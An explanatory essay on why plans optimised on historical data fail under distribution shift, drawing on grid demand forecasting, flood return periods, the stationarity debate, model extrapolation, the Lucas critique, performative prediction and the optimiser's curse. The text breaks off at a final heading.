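# Optimising on historical data in turbulent times: why forecasts fail and how new vulnerabilities arise

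## What does it mean to optimise on historical data, and what changes in a crisis?

Optimising on historical data means using records of past conditions to find the best plan, usually the one with the lowest cost, and then acting on it. Electricity grid operators do this every day when they decide which power stations to run. Hospitals set staffing levels from past admissions, and engineers size drains and flood walls from decades of rainfall and river measurements. The practice works well when future conditions resemble past ones. They may not during disasters and pandemics or as the climate changes, and bad plans do the most harm in those situations.

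### From a record of demand to a running power station

PJM operates the high-voltage grid across a large part of the eastern United States. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment, and a large power station can take hours to start, so PJM needs to estimate demand a day ahead.

To forecast demand, PJM (2023) combines a weighted average of three vendors' weather forecasts with past demand, past weather and a flag for weekdays and holidays. It feeds these into 15 forecasting models. Some are neural networks, programs whose internal weights a computer adjusts until the output matches past examples. Others are simpler, such as the "similar day" algorithms described in PJM (2018), which search the archive for days whose weather pattern matches the forecast. Thanksgiving "is like no other day of the year", the PJM meteorologist Elizabeth Anastasio remarked in PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts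 Show Larger Grid Picture*, but the archive contains earlier Thanksgivings. An extreme cold spell may have no match there, so operators also adjust the forecast by hand, using "experience and judgement" (PJM, 2020). PJM aims to keep the forecast within 3% of actual use, according to its *Load Forecasting Supports Reliability and Efficiency*.

The forecast then goes to an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest workable schedule. In a public lecture on PJM's system, Chen (2024) described an optimiser that minimises total production cost or, in another version, maximises social benefit. Its constraints require supply to equal demand, reserves to stay above a set level, power lines to stay within their limits, and each plant to stay within its own minimum, maximum and rate of change. It produces an output level for every plant, a quantity of reserve and a set of prices. Deciding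 which plants to switch on, which engineers call unit commitment, also involves the cost of starting a plant and of keeping it running at no output, according to ISO New England, which operates the New England grid.

PJM's Day-Ahead Market clears on the demand that buyers bid for, not on PJM's own forecast. PJM uses its forecast to commit plants a day ahead, to decide which plants may close for maintenance, and to dispatch plants on the day itself. According to FERC, the federal energy regulator, operators revise the plan every few minutes to meet actual demand. That corrects many errors, but only with plants that are already running or can start quickly. Errors in the long-term forecast last longer. PJM's *Load Forecasting* describes how PJM uses that forecast in the auctions where plants commit years ahead to be available, and in planning new transmission lines.

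### Models, losses and two distributions

A model here is a rule that estimates an outcome from inputs, such as electricity demand in megawatts from the hour and tomorrow's temperature. A loss function assigns a number to each error. If the loss is the square of the error in megawatts, one miss of 1,000 counts as much as a hundred misses of 100. Fitting the model means choosing the rule f that minimises the average loss over n past cases, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

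*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that a low average loss on past cases is a reliable sign of a low loss on later ones only if both sets of cases come from the same distribution. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) uses P for the historical distribution, the pattern that the past data came from, and Q for the deployment distribution, the pattern that holds when someone uses the plan. For an ambulance service, P might describe the number of calls per night over the last five winters, and Q the number on the night of an ice storm.

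Cheng and colleagues show how the gap affects a decision using the textbook newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand. If each unit too many costs h and each unit too few costs b, the best order is the b/(b+h) quantile of demand, the level that demand stays within with probability b/(b+h). A hospital faces the same problem when it decides how many beds to open. If a missing bed costs nine times as much as an idle one, the hospital should open enough beds to meet need on nine days in ten. If daily need has followed a bell curve with an average of 100 beds and a standard deviation of 10, that comes to 113 beds. If an epidemic then raises the average to 110 and nothing else changes, 113 beds fall short on almost four days in ten instead of one. The hospital's choice was correct for P, but need no longer follows P. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat constructing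 a suitable Q as the central task, while distributionally robust optimisation guards against a set of candidate distributions at once.

Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. A heatwave may bring a week of 38°C afternoons, which are rare in the record, while households respond to 38°C as they did before. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes. Once many houses have solar panels, households draw less power from the grid on a sunny 25°C noon than they did in the same weather ten years earlier. Tamang and colleagues describe electricity demand as a common case in which models trained on past usage times, temperature and humidity fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. The two kinds of shift often occur together, but they call for different responses.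 Under covariate shift, the old relation is still worth estimating, but few past cases are close to the new conditions. Collecting more data from before a concept shift only gives a more precise estimate of a relation that no longer holds.

The record can also misrepresent P itself. On 16 September 1999, during Hurricane Floyd, an observer at Murfreesboro, North Carolina, recorded 11.10 inches of rain. The archive held 1.10 inches until staff reviewing the data found the error, according to the National Weather Service's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026). The record can also be a biased sample, which Tamang and colleagues list among the causes of shift. Floods, for example, damage the gauges that measure them, so the missing values are not random.

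### Stationarity and return periods

Planners who work from historical records usually assume stationarity, which means that the statistical properties of a process stay the same over time. Formally, the joint probability distribution of the values at any set of dates is unchanged if all the dates shift by the same amount. A stationary river's flow can still vary, even with a wet decade followed by a dry one, but its average, its variability and the chance of a flood of a given size stay constant.

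Flood engineering has relied heavily on stationarity, the assumption that the statistical properties of a series do not change over time. An analyst takes the highest flow of each year, fits a probability distribution to the series and reads off the flow that corresponds to a chosen probability. The US Geological Survey's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* names stationarity as a primary assumption of this method. British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surge also assume stationarity, according to the UK government's *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*. Mean sea level is the only variable that British practice routinely treats as changing.

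The results usually appear as return periods, the average time between events of at least a given size if conditions do not change. *What is a 1,000-year storm and why does it matter?* (Costello, 2026) points out that the "1,000-year storm" of news reports is a storm with a 0.1% chance of happening in any one year, not one that comes once a millennium. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, gives its rainfall estimates directly as yearly probabilities, which are harder to misread. A house exposed to a 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance each year, has a 26% chance of at least one such flood over a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the yearly chance is really 2%, the figure is 45%, but the owner could not tell this from the label "100-year flood".

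### The argument over the death of stationarity

In 2008 the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six co-authors declared that "stationarity is dead" and should no longer be the default assumption in water planning. Warming changes how much water the air can hold, how much precipitation falls as snow and how fast the land dries, so the distribution of floods and droughts must be changing too. Engineers had long adjusted their estimates for the effects of dams, drainage and growing cities. *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015) explains that those causes lay within one river basin, so engineers could test their methods on others. Climate change acts on the whole globe, so engineers have no separate case on which to test their methods.

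Several hydrologists objected. Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, questioned whether stationarity was dead or had merely taken second place. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, made the fullest case, arguing that change alone does not prove non-stationarity, since stationary processes change all the time. Anyone using a non-stationary model has to specify how the statistics change over time and needs a reason to trust that specification. A known history of urban growth in a river basin would provide one, but uncertain climate projections might not. Such a model also has more parameters to estimate from the same short record, so its estimates vary more, and it may be more biased if the projections are unreliable.

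Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, applied this to three published American examples (Little Sugar Creek in Charlotte, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in Trenton), recalculating the results with confidence intervals. Where analysts had inferred the form of the trend from the flood series alone, the extra complexity could bring no practical gain in accuracy, and the wrong form could give physically inconsistent results. They recommended keeping stationary models in such cases, while allowing properly for uncertainty and for the tendency of wet and dry years to cluster.

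In their reply, Milly and colleagues agreed that every model needs a stationary random part and that added parameters add variance. They also admitted that nobody had yet found a suitable successor to stationarity, and they denied ever proposing to rely on climate projections alone. But they thought it dangerous to wait for the record to show whether there is a trend. A real trend can stay hidden in noise for decades, so a statistical test that finds no trend may have missed one, while the structure being designed will stand through the years in which the trend grows.

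The remaining disagreement between the two camps is largely about estimation, and a made-up example shows how the better method depends on the size of the bias. Suppose that a stationary estimate of a river's 100-year flood is 10% too low on average, with a random error of 10%, and that a non-stationary estimate has no bias but a random error of 20%. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 14% for the stationary estimate and 20% for the non-stationary one, so the stationary estimate is more accurate. If its bias grows to 25% over the life of the structure, its error rises to 27% and it becomes the less accurate of the two. A stationary baseline is therefore easier to defend for works that will soon need replacing than for a long-lived dam. In either case, it needs a wider margin than the record alone would suggest.

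*A generalized design flood estimation framework under stationary and non-stationary scenarios* (2025) still calls the argument "ever-ongoing", but practice is changing. In *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate* (2026), on the European Geosciences Union's blog, the hydrologist Sergiy Vorogushyn describes a possible successor to current practice. A typical climate-model run covers a 30-year future period only once, which provides far too little data for estimating extreme floods. Vorogushyn's group therefore uses the model's air-pressure patterns and temperatures to steer a statistical weather generator, produces several thousand years of synthetic daily weather, and runs a river model on the result. He adds that the method's robustness still needs thorough evaluation.

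In the United States, NOAA is replacing Atlas 14, the rainfall standard behind many drainage designs, with Atlas 15, which no longer assumes that rainfall patterns stay the same over time. In May 2026 the National Weather Service expected to release preliminary figures for the contiguous states by September. A pilot in Montana had included a second volume projecting future rainfall, but Smith (2025), presenting the project for NOAA, said the full release would contain only present-day estimates. A storm drain built to that standard would reflect the trend so far but would not account for changes in rainfall during its working life.

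### What makes a period turbulent

Slow drift at least gives planners years to argue. In a crisis several difficulties reach a model within days or weeks.

In a crisis, inputs reach or exceed the limits of the historical record. The summer of 2026 was the warmest in the 132-year record for the contiguous United States, 0.4°F above the previous highs of 1936 and 2021, as K-LOVE's *Just Released* (2026) reported from NOAA data. People also change their behaviour, which causes concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. In 2008 Google researchers found that searches about flu tracked the illness, and they built a model to predict outbreaks. By 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and Google dropped it in 2015. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the failure partly to changes in how people searched, some of them caused by Google's own product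 changes, though the company has released few details. According to CSET, new policies during the COVID-19 pandemic altered both how many people fell ill and how many got tested, so the outcome and the input data changed at the same time. Most of the COVID-19 models that worked forecast only five days ahead.

Stresses that seemed separate can coincide. If a surge in demand and a loss of generation each have a 1% chance on a given day and are independent, both will happen on about one day in 10,000. If the same cold causes both, as it did in Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, they may coincide on closer to one day in 100. A planner who estimates each risk well but ignores the link between them will underestimate the chance of the most serious days, when both happen.

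There is also little time to collect new data in a crisis. A speech-recognition service can take in new data continuously, and a slightly outdated version does little harm, so CSET counts such uses among the safest for machine learning. A flood engineer gets only one new data point a year, the annual peak. A hospital in the first week of an epidemic has a week of data, from patients who may not resemble those of the second month, and must already decide which operations to cancel.

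### Forecast, decision and protection

When Q has moved away from P, planners need to find out three things: whether the forecast is wrong, and whether it errs in a consistent direction; whether the decision based on it is fragile; and whether the protection itself creates a new danger. Measuring forecast accuracy cannot answer the second or third question. A 5% error in expected demand is an inconvenience on a grid with 15% spare capacity but may force blackouts on a grid with 2%. A levee can hold for forty years, exactly as its designers calculated, and in that time draw thousands of homes onto the land behind it.

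## Why do forecasts go wrong when conditions leave the record?

Forecasts fail outside the record for several reasons, and a crisis usually combines them. Some failures would happen even if conditions had not changed, because the record was short.

### Short records

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any one year, so there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that 50 years of data contain none. A planner with 50 years of river levels therefore probably has no record of a flood as large as a 100-year design must withstand, and has to estimate its size from smaller floods.

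New records also occur in a climate that is not changing. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025) explain in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* that if yearly values are independent and come from one distribution, each of n years is equally likely to hold the highest value. The chance that the latest year sets a record is therefore 1/n, whatever the distribution. By the same reasoning, the chance that the highest value in 60 years falls in the last ten is 10/60, or one in six. A substation that can just survive the worst flood of the past 50 years therefore has a one-in-six chance of facing a worse one within the next decade. Among 51 towns with 50-year records and unrelated weather, an average of one will break its record in the next year.

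The 1/n rule does not predict the margin by which a record will be broken. Fischer and colleagues show that this margin depends on how quickly the probability of events falls as their size increases. If it falls slowly, as it often does for rainfall, the margins tend to grow as more years of data accumulate. In *How climate change is fuelling record-breaking extreme weather*, Fischer (2025) therefore finds it unsurprising that some storms beat the previous rainfall record by 20–50%, although each degree of warming increases rainfall intensity by only about 7%.

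Even a long record can also contain little evidence about extremes. Ordinary weather fronts and violent thunderstorms both bring heavy rain, but the thunderstorms may produce nearly all the extremes. If they cause the year's heaviest rain in only one year out of five, a 50-year record holds about ten years of evidence on them.

### A moving baseline

Small changes in average conditions can cause large changes in the chance of an extreme. Engineers often describe yearly maxima with the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that a year's maximum exceeds x is 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)). The location μ sets where typical values lie, and the scale β sets their spread. For a river with a location of 500 and a scale of 100, the 100-year flood is 960 cubic metres per second.

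Now suppose the location rises by one scale unit, to 600. The average yearly maximum increases by 18%, but the chance of exceeding 960 in a given year increases from 1% to 2.7%, so the old 100-year flood becomes roughly a 37-year flood.

The same drift makes new records more frequent. Fischer and colleagues give an approximation for bell-curve data with a steady trend. In their formula, a trend of just 1% of a standard deviation per year raises the chance of a new record from 2% to about 3% on a 50-year record. Observed changes are much larger. From 2016 to 2024, all-time daily heat records on land were about four times as frequent as in a stable climate, and daily rainfall records were more than 40% more frequent. In the Pacific Northwest, the hottest five-day spell of the year has set 14 records in 75 years, compared with about five expected in a stable climate.

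The number of new heat records depends on how fast the climate is warming, not on how warm it already is. If warming stopped, new records would become rarer, but heatwaves would remain more common than they used to be. A planner who watched only for new records might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

### How models continue beyond their data

Every model produces a prediction for conditions outside its data, and that prediction depends heavily on the type of model. Suppose that a city's electricity demand, in gigawatts, is 50 + 0.1 × (T − 20)², where T is the afternoon temperature in °C, and that the record evenly covers temperatures from 20 to 35°C. Demand is 72.5 GW at 35°C and, if the curve continues, will be 90 GW at 40°C.

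A decision tree sorts past cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature was above 34°C. Its forecast for a new case is the average outcome of the group the case falls into. A linear model fits one straight line to all the data. A ReLU network is a common type of neural network. The output of each unit is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, so the network's forecasts are many short straight pieces joined together. The table applies when each model fits the record as well as its form allows.

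| Model | How it continues above 35°C | Forecast for 40°C |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Repeats the average of its hottest group, 34–35°C | 71 GW |
| Linear model | Extends its one line | 76 GW |
| ReLU network | Extends its last straight piece | 87.5 GW |

All three forecasts are too low. This is a prediction distortion, meaning an error with a consistent direction. It is separate from the apparent underprediction that arises when analysts evaluate forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme. But if every air conditioner in the city were already running at full power at 35°C, demand would stay at 72.5 GW however hot it got. The tree's forecast would then be only 1.5 GW too low, and the network's would be 15 GW too high. The most accurate model within the historical record may not be the most accurate outside it, and no type of model is best in every case.

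The tree's behaviour follows from how it works. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a random forest, which averages many trees, can never forecast a value outside the range of past outcomes. In forecasts of corn yields, some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data, and the forest did no better than linear regression. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports a worse failure. On the most stressed day in the data, one input reached 15.3, while its maximum in training was 7.5. Tree-based models scored an R² of −12.46 on one target and −113.44 on another, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always forecasting the average. The paper recommends neural networks for such conditions, but the air-conditioner example shows why that advice does not hold in every case.

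Neural networks have no built-in rule for continuing a curve beyond their training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of a simplified, infinitely wide ReLU network approaches a straight line in every direction away from the data. In their experiments, ordinary networks did this almost at once, and a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their output.

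The curve continues differently beyond the training data when the network uses other kinds of unit. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3, where it rises no higher than 9. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are common in language models, kept rising but far too slowly. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Each network fitted the training range almost exactly, so a test on data from that range would not have revealed these errors.

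More data from inside the range does not solve this. When Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell about eightfold because the network placed its straight pieces better, but the new points contained no information about the curve beyond 3. They also discuss earlier findings that networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant forecast, close to the best single guess for the training data. They consider this more dangerous in some respects than a wild forecast, because people are less likely to question a plausible, middling number.

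A case can also be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was fitted on, even when each of its inputs is within the usual range. If every cold night in a grid's record was also calm, a model fitted on that record cannot separate the effect of cold from the effect of still air. A cold, windy night is then a new combination, even though the record includes many cold nights and many windy ones.

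### When the relation itself changes

In concept shift, the inputs may look ordinary. Suppose that 4% of the people who arrive at a hospital's emergency department normally need intensive care, so 300 arrivals mean 12 patients. In an epidemic, people with minor complaints stay at home. Arrivals fall to 200, but 15% of them need intensive care. The old rule's forecast drops from 12 intensive care patients to 8, while the actual number rises to 30. An automatic check for unusual inputs might not catch the problem, because the hospital also gets 200 arrivals on a quiet holiday.

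*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a measured reversal of this kind at a large US online retailer, which wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. Its training data came from January to September 2012, when no discount exceeded 20%. In October 2012 the company launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. Customers who received large discounts by email had been more likely to leave before the promotion, but were less likely to leave after it.

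The company's models were about 7% less accurate on customers who joined after the promotion. Accuracy here means the chance that a model ranks a random customer who left above a random customer who stayed, so guessing would score 0.5. It fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a tree-based model. The reversal may not explain the whole loss, because the promotion also attracted different customers. Both models lost almost the same amount of accuracy, which suggests that another type of model would not have helped much.

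### People respond to policies

Some relationships change because people respond to the plan itself. Suppose a county orders an evacuation about once in ten years and 80% of residents leave each time. If the county starts ordering evacuations twice a year, it cannot count on 80% leaving, since residents will learn that most orders are not followed by a disaster. The levee effect, in which flood protection attracts new building, is another example.

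In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas raised a general objection to the way economists judged policies. Their models had the form F(y, x, θ, ε), where y is the present state of the economy, x is policy and other outside influences, θ is a set of numbers describing how people behave, and ε is chance. Economists estimated θ from past data, then changed x to see what a new policy would do. Lucas argued that θ reflects decisions people made under the policies they expected at the time. If the policy changes, people make different decisions and θ changes too.

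Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. A leading study had estimated the credit's effect as if firms expected it to be permanent. But governments used the credit to fight recessions, so firms could expect it to end and had a reason to invest while it lasted. Lucas calculated that a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method gave.

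The best-known application is to the Phillips curve, the observed link between higher inflation and lower unemployment. In Lucas's model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they partly mistake general inflation for higher demand for their own goods. While average inflation is steady, the trade-off between inflation and output looks reliable in the data. If a government tries to exploit it by keeping inflation permanently higher, firms come to expect the higher rate and the extra output disappears.

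Lucas did not deny that the models of the time made good short-term forecasts, but objected to treating that success as evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas thought such predictions were possible when a government announces a clear rule and people understand it, because researchers can then study how behaviour varies with the rule. They cannot do this with improvised measures, which governments often use in emergencies. Economists have never settled how much the critique matters in practice. Marcellino and Salmon note that some accept it almost without question and many ignore it.

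### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast can alter behaviour even if no policy changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. Using a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of cases D(θ), so the relevant measure of the model's error is its average loss on D(θ), which they call the performative risk. We cannot calculate this risk from the historical distribution P, because P came from whatever model was in use before.

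Unlike the bank's forecast, public warnings often make the predicted event less likely. Suppose a grid operator publishes a demand forecast of 100 GW, and customers respond by saving enough power to bring demand down to 95. The operator publishes 95 the next time. Customers worry less, save less, and use 97.5. Each extra gigawatt in the forecast makes customers save another half a gigawatt, so the forecasts eventually settle at about 96.7, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining on the new data no longer changes the model. If customers instead saved one and a half gigawatts for each extra gigawatt in the forecast, the forecasts would swing further from the stable point each time.

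Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is smooth and curved strongly enough, and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in behaviour. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. They also assume that a given model produces the same distribution of data each time it is used. That is reasonable for a bank in a normal year but not for a hospital in an epidemic, because the disease is spreading while people react to the forecasts.

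A stable forecast does not always have the lowest error, because a forecast that influences the outcome can also make it easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers for their example, the stable forecast for one kind of case is a 75% chance of heads, and heads then comes up 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% is wrong, as heads then comes up only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower because the result of the toss has become more predictable.

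Accuracy may not be the right goal. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), forecasters can always find predictions that shape outcomes and still match them on average, but these predictions are not always desirable. The bank's forecast, for example, comes true partly because of the harm it causes. Conversely, an evacuation warning that saves everyone will look like a false alarm in a simple comparison of predicted and actual deaths.

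### What to do with the crisis years

After a crisis, its data become part of the record, and whoever fits the next model has to decide how to treat them. Suppose a hospital admitted 100 patients a day in four ordinary winters and 160 a day in two pandemic winters. If it keeps all six winters, the average is 120, which matches neither kind of winter. If it drops the pandemic winters, the average is 100, and if it gives them half weight, the average is 112.

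The hospital can also flag the pandemic months by adding an input that is 1 during the pandemic and 0 otherwise. The model then estimates 100 for an ordinary winter and 160 for a pandemic one, but someone still has to judge which kind is coming. In an ordinary linear regression, a separate flag for every pandemic month has the same effect on the other estimates as deleting those months. A single flag for the whole period lets the average level of admissions change but keeps the effect of other inputs, such as temperature, the same as before.

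Economists faced a similar choice after the Depression and the Second World War. Lucas observed that forecasters in the 1970s rarely used the available data for 1929–46. This contradicted the theory they professed, which held that more data should always improve the estimates and that extreme values are especially informative. Lucas attributed the practice to drift in behaviour over time, which makes old data less relevant. Methods that gave less weight to the distant past had forecast well over short periods.

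Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied how much weight old data should get. Their method chooses the rule that minimises α times the error on the new data plus (1 − α) times the error on the old data. An α of 1 uses only the new data, and an α of 0 uses only the old. A value in between can weight every case equally or give old cases less weight. The best value depends on how different the two sets are, their sizes and how complex the model is. In a test on classifying opinions in text, well-chosen weights did better than using only old data, using only new data or weighting all cases equally.

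That test did not involve a crisis, but the same reasoning applies to a hospital with five months of data since a pandemic. Those months are relevant, but there are so few of them that estimates would be erratic if the hospital discarded everything older. It can reasonably compromise by giving the pandemic years less weight when planning for an ordinary winter. But it should give those years full weight when deciding how many emergency beds to hold in reserve, because they may be its only evidence of how bad a winter can get.

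### Why no method can guarantee accuracy

In the city whose record stops at 35°C, demand at 40°C could be 90 GW or 72.5 GW. The record is the same in either case, so any forecasting method, however sophisticated, gives the same forecast. The two values are 17.5 GW apart, so in one of the cases the forecast must be wrong by at least 8.75 GW. Assuming covariate shift does not help, because the relation between temperature and demand stays the same throughout in both cases, so the assumption cannot rule out either one.

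For rules that sort cases into two classes, such as "shortage" and "no shortage", Ben-David and colleagues worked out what can be guaranteed if P and Q are linked. Leaving aside the uncertainty from limited samples, their bound is

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

Here h is the rule, and ε_P(h) is the share of cases it gets wrong under the historical distribution P. The planner wants to know the left-hand side, ε_Q(h), which is the rule's error under the deployment distribution Q.

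The divergence d(P, Q) measures only the changes in the inputs that matter to the type of rule in use. For example, two rules for predicting shortages might disagree on 5% of past days and 30% of new ones. The past data did little to show which rule was better, and the choice now matters much more. The term ½d is the largest change in how often any two rules of that type disagree, so here it is at least 25 percentage points. Planners can estimate the divergence without knowing any new outcomes, for example by training a program to tell old inputs from new ones. The easier they are to tell apart, the larger the divergence.

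The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the errors under P and Q that any single rule of that type can achieve. If λ is small, at least one available rule works in both settings. If the error under P is 5%, ½d is 25 points and λ is 3 points, the error under Q is at most 33%. The actual error may be far lower, since the bound describes the worst case.

The bound accounts for concept shift through λ. If the inputs stay the same but every "shortage" becomes "no shortage" and vice versa, the divergence is zero, but λ is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. Measuring λ requires outcomes from Q, and hardly any are available at the start of a crisis. A planner can therefore check whether the inputs have changed, but has to assume that some single rule still works for both periods.

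Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that any method without outcomes from Q needs such assumptions. Success can be guaranteed only if the inputs are similar and one rule works in both settings, even when covariate shift is also assumed. They also found that a popular remedy, giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, can greatly improve the results on one task and ruin them on another, although the data available beforehand look the same for both.

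### When a shift does no harm

Many shifts are harmless. If a model is accurate at every temperature from 20 to 35°C, it will stay accurate in a summer with twice as many 33°C days. But a model that is less accurate at some temperatures than at others can get worse when the mix of days changes. The straight line in the city example is 3.75 GW too low at 35°C, which hardly affects its average error while such days are rare but will increase it if they become common.

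A model with the correct form can also be right beyond its data. Rocha and colleagues give the example of the function |x|, two straight lines that meet at zero. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero can continue it correctly at any distance, because the network produces straight lines. The data must also show every bend. A ReLU network can represent a saw blade with fifty teeth, but if its training data include only three, it will not produce the other forty-seven. Xu and colleagues proved that their simplified network learns a straight-line relation correctly everywhere if it has enough data covering every direction.

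Rocha and colleagues go further, arguing that a model generalises beyond its data only if its structure matches the process that produced them. That standard is stricter than planning requires. In the city example, the ReLU network's forecast is 0.1 GW too low at 36°C, which is negligible, but 2.5 GW too low at 40°C. An approximation can be good enough for a short distance beyond the record, though how far depends on how sharply the true curve bends.

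Xu and colleagues suggest building the right kind of curve into the model or its inputs. If the linear model receives (T − 20)² as its input instead of T, it forecasts 90 GW at 40°C, which is exactly right if demand keeps following the curve. If the air conditioners are already running at full power at 35°C, the same forecast is 17.5 GW too high. Data up to 35°C cannot show which is true, but a survey of the city's air conditioners and the power they draw might, as might demand data from a hotter city with similar buildings.

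## How does optimisation turn a forecasting error into a fragile system?

Optimisation removes capacity that looks unnecessary under the forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the system may need that capacity, so a modest error can cause a large shortage. The simplest case is a single decision about how much capacity to build.

### The cheapest capacity

Suppose that a utility expects each year's peak demand to follow a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 5. A unit of capacity costs 1 a year whether or not anyone uses it, and a unit of unmet demand costs 20. If K is capacity and D is demand, the expected yearly cost is

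K + 20 × E[max(D − K, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all possible levels of demand. As in the newsvendor problem, the best choice is a quantile of demand. One more unit of capacity costs 1 and saves 20 whenever demand exceeds K, so the utility should stop adding units when the chance of a shortage has fallen to 1/20, or 5%. On a bell curve, this point lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average, which gives a capacity of 108.2. The expected shortfall is 0.10 units a year, and the total expected cost is 110.3.

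If demand then changes to an average of 108 and a standard deviation of 10, the chance of a shortage rises from 5% to 49%, even though average demand has risen by only 8% and is still just below capacity. The expected shortfall rises from 0.10 to 3.9 units, and the total cost from 110.3 to 185.8. The higher average and the wider spread together increase the shortfall by more than the sum of their separate effects. The higher average alone would raise it to 1.9 units, and the wider spread alone to 1.2.

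Under the original forecast, demand exceeds 115 in about one year in 740, and raising capacity from 114 to 115 would save roughly 0.04 a year and cost 1. After the change, demand exceeds 115 in about one year in four, and the same extra unit would save slightly more than 5. An optimiser working from the old forecast would always have removed that unit, while a utility that had bought capacity carelessly might have owned it.

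### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the plan that looks best also introduces an error, even if conditions stay the same. Suppose a hospital compares two plans that would each actually cost 100. Its estimate for each plan is equally likely to be 90 or 110, so neither estimate is biased. The hospital picks the plan with the lower estimate. That estimate is 110 one time in four, when both estimates are 110, and 90 otherwise, so it averages 95. The chosen plan will therefore cost 5 more than the hospital expected, on average. With ten such plans, at least one estimate is almost certain to be 90, and the average overrun is close to 10.

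On average, analysts overestimate the value of the option that looks best. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice between three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values are spaced 1.0 apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the average shortfall is still 0.54. At a spacing of 2.0 it drops to 0.21. The original paper had reported shortfalls of 0.22 and 0.05 for these two spacings, so the shortfall shrinks much more slowly than first reported as the gaps between options widen.

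The more options are compared, the further the chosen one tends to fall short of its estimate. With 30 equally good options, the average shortfall is about twice the standard deviation of the estimates. Contractors who bid for work face a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the lowest bidder is likely to be the one who most underestimated the cost.

The choice itself may be sensible. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the problem is the optimistic estimate of what the choice will achieve. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes this overestimate from regret, the loss from not picking the best available option. In the hospital example, the regret is zero because the plans are equally good, but the budget is still 5 too low.

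These errors add up when a plan consists of many small choices. If a hospital chooses between two such plans for each of 20 wards, random errors in the 20 estimates would normally tend to cancel out, but the hospital has picked the lower estimate every time, so its total budget is about 100 too low on a true cost of 2,000. Safety estimates have the same problem, because a manager who looks for the cheapest roster with an estimated risk of shortage below 5% is more likely to accept rosters whose risk the model underestimates.

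The curse also applies when a planner tests decisions directly on past data. If a utility picks the capacity that would have been cheapest over the last 20 winters, its average cost over those winters will tend to be lower than its cost in future ones. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that

E[minₓ Â(x)] ≤ minₓ E[Â(x)]

where Â(x) is the average past cost of decision x. For any one capacity fixed in advance, past cost is a fair guide to future cost in an unchanging climate. The lowest of many past costs is not, because it partly reflects the accidents of those 20 winters. In machine learning this is known as overfitting.

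Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the average for options of its kind. If true costs vary between plans as much as estimates vary around the true cost, each estimate moves halfway, so a plan that looks 20 cheaper than average counts as 10 cheaper. Less certain estimates move further, so a well-studied plan can rank above a poorly studied one that originally looked better. But the planner needs to know how much true costs vary between plans, and usually has to estimate that from the same historical record.

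### Why more data may not remove the curse

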